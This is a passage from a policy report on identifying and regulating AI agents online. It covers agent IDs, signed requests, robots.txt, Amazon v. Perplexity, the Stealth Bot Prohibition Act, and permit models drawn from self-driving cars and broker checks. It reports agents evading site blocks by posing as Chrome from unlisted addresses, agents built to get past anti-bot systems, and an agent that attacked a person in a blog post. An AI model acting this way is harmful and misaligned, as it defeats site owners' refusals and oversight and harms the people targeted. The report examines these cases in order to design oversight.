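Chan and colleagues designed their IDs with these chains in mind. Each ID has a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which can be any information about that instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of that plane and to facts about every plane of the same model. The Lisbon agent's attributes might include the developer's safety tests, a certificate, past incidents involving the same model, and the ID of any agent that started it. If a hotel sub-agent sent spam, an investigator could use that last attribute in the sub-agent's ID to find the original agent, and from there perhaps the operator.

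An instance in this framework is much smaller than what most people would call an agent. It is one context window (the text a model is working from) together with the user who began it. Asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this simple definition ignores memory, and offer a more general one that accounts for it. The choice of definition has legal consequences, because a permit for each instance would mean a new permit for every booking, while a permit for each product would cover millions of separate sessions as one agent.

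Different parties would see different attributes. An airline might see the certificate, while only a government investigator could see the user's name. Chan and colleagues think including the user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure. They admit it may be difficult to stop recipients from passing the name on.

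The airline also needs reasons to believe the ID. According to Chan and colleagues, the ID must not have been altered on the way, must really come from the claimed issuer, and must belong to the instance presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can ensure the first two. The third is harder, because an attacker might copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest adapting techniques that bind a record of origin to a photograph or other content. Finally, the airline has to trust the issuer, and they warn that meeting all these conditions is still not enough.

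Agent IDs work best when a company runs the agents and can attach an ID to each customer's session. Someone who runs a model on their own computer or a rented one would have to issue the ID themselves, and could put false information in it. The ID also has to link to a record of what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore considers identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring.

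Chan and colleagues acknowledge risks to privacy and security, and uncertainty about how IDs would affect society. They recommend only limited experiments. They think a payment service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in, which is much less strict than requiring a permit. They also point out that encrypted web connections became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines promoted them. Agent IDs may not spread so easily, because sites may turn away agents that are labeled, whereas encryption made a website look safer to its visitors.

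*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft, describes the nearest equivalent among current web proposals, a "Signature Agent Card". An operator would publish a file listing its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys, much like an entry in a voluntary register. Because the operator writes the card, an airline would have to decide how far to believe it.

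### Domain names and decentralised identifiers

Any identifier needs a reliable way to get from a name to the right public key. Web Bot Auth normally uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of servers. The main alternative is a decentralised identifier (DID), which its owner can create without renting a name from a registrar. Other people's software can use the DID to look up a document containing the owner's public keys. Some DIDs rely on a blockchain for this lookup, and others on an ordinary website.

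An agent could use a different DID with each airline, which would make it harder for airlines to link their records of the same customer. But there are now more than 200 methods for looking up DIDs, and few developers could support them all. A new DID also has no history, so the airline would still need somebody it trusts to vouch for the operator.

DNSid, a design from a project called Innovation Labs, would tie each agent's lasting identity to an existing domain name, which most businesses already have, and support it with cryptographic proof. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's TCP/IP protocol, joined the project's advisory council in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body.

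The Agent Name Service, now a project of the Linux Foundation, takes a similar approach. Sine (2026) argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses could use the service to verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether either has changed. He imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The agent's customers would have no obvious sign that anything had changed.

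Both projects come from the domain name business. Innovation Labs is a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain name registries, and Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Reusing the existing system is still sensible, since it would be far cheaper than building another. But controlling a domain name doesn't establish a person's identity, and a fraudster can rent one cheaply under false details. Sine's claim about software versions is also hard to verify from outside, because an airline has to rely on what the operator's computer reports unless special hardware confirms which program is running. A government that wanted stronger identification could issue agent codes itself and check the applicants.

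### The standards after November 2026

At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several engineers asked the new Web Bot Auth working group to define the problem before discussing solutions. According to the meeting notes (IETF, 2025), Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Jonathan Hoyland warned about impersonation, since anyone can put someone else's public key on their own site. The current draft partly addresses Hoyland's concern by requiring every signature to cover the directory address, so nobody can relabel another operator's request without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major also recommend that directories prove they have access to the private keys that match the public keys they list.

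The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The group can still change it, and it will expire in March 2027 unless someone updates it.

Standards for delegation are less settled. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, written after the IETF's November meeting, Flanagan (2026) tries to make sense of the competing proposals. Two independent ones are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF group that works on identities for running software is developing a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System. The OAuth group has spent the autumn examining whether its assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement.

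Work on tracing delegation is at an even earlier stage. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for an exploratory session in July, although Flanagan reports that a session on the subject took place in November. A legislature that wanted to require signed requests today could cite a fairly mature draft, but to require agents to prove whom they act for, it would have to choose among unfinished proposals or leave the method open.

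Companies have begun using these signatures before the standards are finished. Cloudflare started accepting them in July 2025, and that October it worked with Visa and Mastercard on agent payment schemes that use the same foundation. According to Rijo, Google signs only some of its agent's requests, describes this as experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI for 21 of the 30 agents it covered. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its web requests, though Google and Amazon have since started signing some of their agents' requests. The index covered prominent products whose developers have reputations to protect, so signing is probably much rarer among agents that hobbyists run at home.

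## Can websites refuse AI agents?

A website can generally turn away an AI agent that it recognises, but recognising one is difficult. The airline in the Lisbon example has four tools. Two are only requests: a robots.txt file, which holds instructions for automated visitors, and newer signals about how AI companies may use a page. The third is its terms of service, a contract that may give it grounds to sue or to close a customer's account. The fourth, technical blocking, is the only one that can physically stop an agent, and it fails if the agent looks like a human customer.

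### Reading a robots.txt file

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading small servers. The IETF published it as a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. A site puts the file at a fixed address, and a crawler is supposed to download it before fetching anything else. The airline's file might look like this:

```
# No collection for AI training
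User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/help
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, and crawlers skip it. The second names GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training material. "Disallow: /" covers every page on the site, because every page's address begins with a slash. The asterisk opens a group of rules for all crawlers that the file doesn't name. Those crawlers should keep out of the booking pages, but they may read the help page because the last line allows it, and the longer, more specific of two conflicting rules applies. The last line doesn't apply to GPTBot, because a crawler with its own group ignores the general one.

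Under RFC 9309, a crawler may go anywhere on a site that has no robots.txt file, but if the server is failing, it must assume that the site has disallowed everything. The specification also states that these rules are not a form of access authorisation. The booking page will still load for a crawler that never downloaded the file. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt, reasoning that the file does not control access to anything.

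Robots.txt rules also identify crawlers by name. The airline can write a rule for GPTBot because OpenAI has published that name, but it has no name for an agent running in the Leeds woman's copy of Chrome. The general group, which covers crawlers the file doesn't name, might apply to her agent. But RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, is written for crawlers, and agent companies dispute whether their products are crawlers.

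### Preferences about AI

A robots.txt file specifies which pages a crawler may visit, but not what its operator may do with them. The airline might want search engines to list its fares but object to AI companies training models on its travel guides. The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to let sites make that distinction. Under its drafts, the airline could add a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt, or send the same preference with each page. A separate label would cover search.

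The group had planned to finish by August 2025, but its members could not agree on how to define the categories, and both of its main documents were still drafts at the end of that year. Its charter excludes enforcement, so even a finished standard would only give sites a clearer way to make a request. Cloudflare published its own version in September 2025, with an additional label for feeding a page into a model to answer someone's question.

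Even that label fits the Lisbon agent poorly, because the preference signals cover the use of text and images, while the airline is mainly concerned with whether software may log in and buy a ticket. The signals matter more for crawlers, and they may gain some legal force in Europe. AI companies that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models promised to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web for training data, but the promise doesn't cover agents running errands.

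### Contracts and blocks

The airline could forbid agents in its terms of service. A contract binds the people who accept it, so the airline would have a stronger case against a customer who accepted the terms when opening a frequent-flyer account than against someone who only looked at public fares. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data company from collecting public pages while logged out. Terms also don't block an agent from visiting the site. To enforce them, the airline has to detect the agent and work out whose it is.

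To stop the agent immediately, the airline needs a technical block. Its server can refuse requests that name an unwanted agent in their user-agent string, come from a data centre, or arrive faster than a person could click. It can also put fares behind a login or show visitors a puzzle designed to be hard for software. Cloudflare filters requests in similar ways for its customers, and in July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Signed requests make it easier to refuse a particular operator, but only if that operator chooses to sign.

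### How many bots obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University tested whether bots obey robots.txt files. Over 40 days, they changed the rules in these files and analysed the logs of the university's own websites to see how bots reacted. The logs recorded visits from 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots complied less often as the rules became stricter. Some types, including the crawlers that supply AI search services, rarely checked the file.

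*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but most of the crawlers behind AI assistants did not. The researchers also surveyed 203 professional artists, who have good reason to want an opt-out, and found that most were unfamiliar with robots.txt.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, estimated in its *State of the Bots* reports that 3.3% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers think that free opt-outs like robots.txt don't work. The increase also doesn't necessarily mean that bots behaved worse, because as more sites disallow AI bots, a bot that behaves as before will commit more violations.

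These numbers mostly cover bots that identify themselves as bots. The AI Agent Index describes some agents designed to get past anti-bot systems and imitate human browsing. Compliance studies can easily miss such agents.

### Is an agent a crawler or a browser?

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of evading websites' refusals. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them by name. To check, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots on them, and asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The answers contained details from the pages.

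According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, further requests arrived with a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT downloaded robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

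Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own, and that BrowserBase made fewer than 45,000 of its daily requests for Perplexity. It called the accusation a publicity stunt by Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots.

Perplexity also made an argument of principle, which has outlasted the dispute about numbers. It argued that a crawler collects and stores pages in bulk, while its assistant fetches a page because a user has just asked a question that requires it. On this view, the assistant is the user's browser, and a site that shows a page to people should not choose which software they use to read it.

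Publishers can reply that a browser brings them a reader who may look at an advertisement or subscribe, while an assistant that returns a summary brings only the cost of serving the page. The case for the Lisbon agent is stronger because the airline gets a sale. But the agent may open far more pages than the woman would have, and she won't see the airline's offer of a hire car.

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user asks their tools to fetch a page. Google says in its documentation that its tools generally ignore the file in this case. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025 to say that robots.txt rules may not apply to pages ChatGPT fetches at a user's request. Anthropic has said that sites can use robots.txt to refuse fetches that its own tools make for users. The same rule may therefore block one company's tools but not another's.

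Perplexity's principle seems reasonable for an agent that runs one errand for one person, but it does not excuse what Cloudflare alleged. If a shop refuses to serve someone's assistant, the assistant may have a fair complaint but isn't entitled to return in disguise. Whether an agent may disguise itself after a refusal is a separate question from whether robots.txt applies to agents, and it soon reached the courts.

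### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI agent called the Assistant. The browser runs on the user's own computer, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

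Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed.

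Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss. Users had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had refused to allow it.

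In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On her reasoning, a customer's consent did not override the site's refusal. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

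On 4 August a Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction, holding that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the Assistant, and only the browser on the customer's machine communicates with Amazon, so the customer gains access, not Perplexity. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to persons and the Assistant is a tool. The panel did not decide whether the customer's consent or Amazon's refusal counts for more. It added that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

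The panel had to address an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that seemed to favor Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had consented. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the panel distinguished the two cases by who accessed the site. *Power Ventures* therefore remains precedent, and a site's refusal may still prevail when a company's own servers connect to the site.

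Whether an agent company can rely on the ruling therefore depends heavily on how its agent is built. If the woman in Leeds were an American customer running the agent on her laptop, her position would resemble that of Comet's users. If a travel company ran the same agent on its own servers, those servers would contact the airline directly, and the company could not count on the decision. Wilson Sonsini advise agent companies to avoid such direct connections for this reason. This creates an odd incentive to avoid running agents in company data centres, where they are easiest to sign and attribute.

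Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks courts may now have to examine how much each provider helps its users, without a clear line to guide them. He also asks what the ruling means for users, who are now considered the ones accessing the site. The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper might then breach their contract with Amazon by using an agent that its maker can lawfully supply.

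Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, and on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place. The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the panel believed, the panel's August reasoning may no longer fit the facts.

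The August decision concerned only a preliminary injunction and the meaning of "access" in two statutes. The panel expressly said it was not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. According to Wilson Sonsini, Amazon or another site could still try suing for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, in this case a server), interference with business relationships, or violation of the copyright rules against circumventing access controls.

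Amazon has shown that a large site can block an agent without waiting for a court. The weekend before it filed the new complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Constantin also reports a more commercial objection, that agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's pages.

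The block on Muse suggests that a determined company can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't declare itself. But Amazon had failed to keep Comet out by similar means, and few sites have comparable resources.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

An opt-out addressed to agents works only if agents identify themselves, but so far doing so has mostly made them easier to block. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would change the incentive by penalising concealment. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026. According to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, wrote the bill.

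The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. The definition expressly includes AI agents, but it also includes any "client" or "user agent". Those terms cover ordinary browsers, so the definition, read literally, includes Chrome even when a person is controlling it.

A "stealth bot" is a bot that interacts with a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. To avoid this label, a bot must identify itself, including through an accurate user-agent string, and disclose its specific nature and purpose, including what will happen to the page's content, such as search indexing or AI training. It must do so when it requests access, in a format the site's operator can read. Today's browsers do not announce a purpose, so a good deal of ordinary software would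 meet the definition.

The bill contains two separate prohibitions, neither of which makes being a stealth bot illegal in itself. The first bars anyone from deploying or directing a stealth bot when this could reasonably be expected to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's commercial or technical operation. The second bars anyone from intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, points out that the second does not require harm.

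The courts would have much to settle in a case like the Lisbon agent's. One visit will not strain an airline's servers, but the airline might argue that agents burden its commercial operation because they skip the seat upgrades and hire cars. Amazon makes a similar complaint about its personalised pages. The agent in the woman's browser sends Chrome's usual string, which is accurate, and it is doubtful that sending nothing more counts as intentional disguise under the second prohibition. A developer that refused a site's request for a distinctive string, as Perplexity did, would be at greater legal risk. The woman herself might also be at risk, because the first prohibition covers anyone who "directs" a bot.

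The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could seek an injunction or a penalty of up to $53,000 for each violation. The bill does not specify whether each request counts as a separate violation. State attorneys general could also sue, including for damages on behalf of their residents. The bill gives websites no right to sue. It also gives the FTC no authority to write regulations, so there would be no standard format for disclosing a purpose unless the industry agreed on one.

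The Act would be a disclosure rule with some identification added, and would not create a register or a permit. The bill requires the software to identify itself but does not clearly require it to name its operator, so it might not have led Scott Shambaugh to the person whose agent attacked him. It also does not require bots to obey robots.txt. A bot that identified itself accurately could ignore a site's refusal and still comply with the Act, leaving the site to block it.

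The House bill was still in the Committee on Energy and Commerce when Brown wrote in September. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 18 November, and 131 organisations signed a letter supporting it, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

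### When an investigator needs to stay hidden

Publishers say they have already tried the alternatives. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, an op-ed supporting the bill, argues that technical fixes fail because bots pose as humans and route their traffic through devices in people's homes. A publisher can't decide which bots to admit or charge if it can't tell a search engine from a data broker. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* describes the bill as a first step towards a working market for news content. This aim is legitimate but broader than protecting servers from overload.

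Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Daly and Noble accept in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots* (2026) that badly behaved bots can slow sites down or take them offline. But EFF has argued against laws of this kind on the ground that servers are harmed by too many requests, not by anonymity, and that a site can limit requests without knowing who sent them. This answers the complaint about overload well, but it is a weaker answer to a publisher who objects to a slow, well-behaved, anonymous bot that copies every article.

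Some useful work also depends on the site not knowing who is visiting or why. Brown gives the example of a researcher testing whether a company charges different people different prices. She sends automated requests from several places and compares the results. If each request announced her name and the purpose of the study, the company could hide the price differences from her. Journalists investigating a business and lawyers collecting evidence against one have the same difficulty. The House bill contains no exception for any of them.

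A similar dispute arose in New York over a state bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. In a letter, EFF and other civil society groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, writing that it would also let media outlets obtain subpoenas to unmask unidentified traffic without showing any misconduct. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, joined them. It agreed that anonymous AI bots were straining publishers' sites and its own, but objected that the bill would harm useful bots as well. An archive can usually identify itself without compromising its work, but site owners who want their old pages forgotten can then block it.

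An exception based on conduct could probably meet most of both sides' needs. If it covered only journalists and academics, somebody would have to decide who qualifies, which is uncomfortably close to licensing reporters. Congress could instead protect anyone who gathers evidence for reporting, research or security testing, sends too few requests to strain the site, and doesn't sell the pages or train models on them. Publishers would still be protected against bulk copying, which is their main objection.

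Such an exception would help a researcher only as a defence in court if the FTC or a state sued. Her undeclared bot and a data broker's would look the same to the airline, which could still block both if it detected them. Data brokers would also claim to be doing research, so a court would need some evidence of purpose from before the visits began. A researcher could lodge a sealed description of her study with a university or a newspaper's lawyers. A freelance reporter might find that harder, and might drop the story rather than rely on a defence that no court had tested.

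The first prohibition would need amending as well. A study that exposes unfair prices could easily "burden" a company's commercial operation by driving away customers, even if the researchers sent only a few hundred requests. Limiting the clause to technical harm would protect the study, but publishers want the word "commercial" because they care most about lost licensing income. Congress could keep the word and exclude losses caused by publishing accurate findings.

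## Are test-vehicle permits a good model?

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would penalise operators who hide their bots, but it would not require anyone to get permission before starting one. California requires a company to have a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it runs a car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads, and the DMV can refuse, restrict or withdraw that permit. This permit is the obvious model for an agent permit because it covers software that acts in public without a person approving each move.

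### California's three permits

The California DMV's latest revision of its autonomous vehicle rules took effect in stages from 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the permit sequence for ordinary cars. A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, and only then applies for deployment, which means running the cars outside a testing programme. Each stage needs its own permit.

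| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience needed first | Trials in controlled conditions that resemble the planned roads | 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver | 50,000 miles on public roads, without a driver if the cars will run without one |
| Proof of ability to pay damages | $5 million | $5 million | Insurance, a bond or self-insurance, in an amount set by statute |
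| Reports include | Crashes, and monthly figures for miles, system failures and hard braking | Crashes, and monthly figures for miles, stranded cars and hard braking | Safety defects, on the day the company reports them to the federal regulator |
| Notice before suspension | 15 days, or none if the hazard is imminent | 15 days, or none if the hazard is imminent | 30 days, or none if the hazard is imminent or the company misrepresented safety information |

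At every stage the company also has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The company writes the argument itself, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an application to list each test car's identification number, number plate and software version. Safety drivers need a good driving record, and the company may not charge members of the public for rides. Before removing the driver, the company must have staff who monitor the cars remotely and answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its cars out of it.

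California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking a deployment permit to specify the conditions its cars can handle, such as road types and weather, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves in any others. The DMV approves the application if the paperwork is complete and testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A deployment permit has no expiry date, while a testing permit lasts two years. A company that wants to run robotaxis must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change in April, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

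The DMV can suspend a permit if the company lets its insurance lapse, breaks the rules or ignores a request for information, or if the DMV has other good cause to think the cars are too dangerous. It can also impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or the return of a safety driver. Since July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

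### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, had a deployment permit in 2023. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

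Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

Cruise published a more forgiving account by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm found that staff had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that connection problems had probably spoiled three of their meetings with officials. It did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators in those meetings. But it found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging beforehand, and that those who attended never pointed it out.

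Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator, which a bad connection does not explain. It did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The Public Utilities Commission also fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

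The DMV had acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the footage, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension was indefinite and that Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers. Police could impound any car that operated under a suspended permit. Cruise could request a hearing, but this did not delay the suspension. The company then chose to stop all its cars nationwide.

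Without a permit system, the injured woman could have sued, and prosecutors could have brought the case that took them until late 2024, but neither would have taken the cars off the road in October. The DMV did not have to prove negligence, or even that the second movement had made her injuries worse, and in its order it said only that the movement may have done so. Misrepresenting safety information was also a ground for suspension, so Cruise's silence counted against it separately from the crash.

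The case also shows weaknesses in the DMV's ability to find problems. Its review did not find the flaw before deployment, and afterwards it depended on Cruise for the evidence. It had also seen earlier signs of trouble. InsideEVs reported that the DMV had asked Cruise to cut its fleet by 50% after a collision with a fire engine. The 2026 rules explicitly give the DMV the power to order such a cut.

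### Brokers as gatekeepers

Financial regulators have faced a problem closer to that of AI agents. The public can't see trading programs, their owners can copy them at will, and they can do enormous damage before anyone notices. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, puts most of the duties on the firms that run these programs. They must test and monitor their systems, set limits that stop erroneous orders, and notify both their own national regulator and the one that supervises the exchange. Exchanges must be able to identify which algorithm produced an order and who initiated it, and supporters of agent identifiers want websites to have roughly the same information about agents. Firms need authorisation to do business, but regulators don't license each algorithm. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must check that they are suitable and control the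 orders they send.

The American rule focuses on the last of these situations. Brokers have direct access to stock exchanges, and by 2010 many were letting customers such as hedge funds trade electronically under the broker's identifier. In some arrangements, known as "naked" access, orders went to the exchange without any checks by the broker. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, but might not know they were happening.

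*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, ended "naked access", in which customers' orders reached the market without passing through a broker's checks. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared this to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence. A broker must now check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, it must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. To show why checking afterwards would be too late, the SEC imagined a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place $720 million of orders.

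Broker checks work because orders have to enter the exchange through somebody who has access. There are far fewer brokers than trading programs, and the SEC already regulates brokers. Because the broker checks the order rather than the program that sent it, nobody has to decide whether an algorithm is safe, and a trader can rewrite it every night without approval. A credit limit works equally well whether a bad order comes from a bug, a thief or a typing error.

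It still depends on the gatekeeper doing its job. On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers had to comply with the rule, a coding defect at the brokerage firm Knight Capital caused its software to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) put the losses at more than $460 million. The $12 million fine settled what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight was supposed to check its own software, which a firm has less reason to suspect than a stranger's.

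For the Lisbon agent, the company that issued the woman's card is the closest equivalent to a broker. It could refuse any payment over £200 without knowing whether she, her agent or a hijacker had asked for it. A company that hosts agents in its data centre could also limit how many emails each one sends. But much of what agents do online doesn't pass through anyone with a duty to check it, including the blog post in which an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh.

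### Where agents differ from cars

A $3,600 fee covers a manufacturer's first ten test cars, and each further batch of up to ten costs $50. Charging by number is sensible for cars because their number plates make them easy to count. A permit for each running copy of an agent would be unworkable, since a single test, like OpenAI's, can involve more than a thousand copies. Permits for companies or products would avoid this problem because both are still easy enough to count.

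A police officer can read the plate of a driverless car that runs a red light, and a car without a plate stands out. A website can't identify an agent that looks like any customer with a browser. (Small drones raise a similar problem, so American rules make most of them broadcast an identifier.) A permit system for agents therefore couldn't rely on the public to spot offenders. It would have to place duties on companies that can recognise an agent without its cooperation, such as the one hosting it, or on payment processors, which can demand identification before they process a payment.

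Public authorities run the roads, while an airline owns its website. Governments could still require permits for agents on private sites, since they regulate what people do on private property all the time. The DMV's authority over self-driving cars comes from a statute rather than from ownership of the roads, and its rules also cover public car parks off the street. But a car with a permit can use the public roads that suit its approved conditions, whereas Amazon could still block an agent with a permit. The permit would therefore be less useful to its holder, and operators would have less reason to apply voluntarily. A large site could also set its own conditions of entry, as stock exchanges do for their members, and so become a kind of permit authority for its own pages.

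Until this year, California did not allow self-driving trucks of 10,001 pounds or more, and the industry made its progress in states such as Texas, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). California lost some business, but the ban still protected its residents, because a truck in Texas can't hit anyone in California. By contrast, an AI agent that was refused a permit in California could run in Texas and still use Californian websites.

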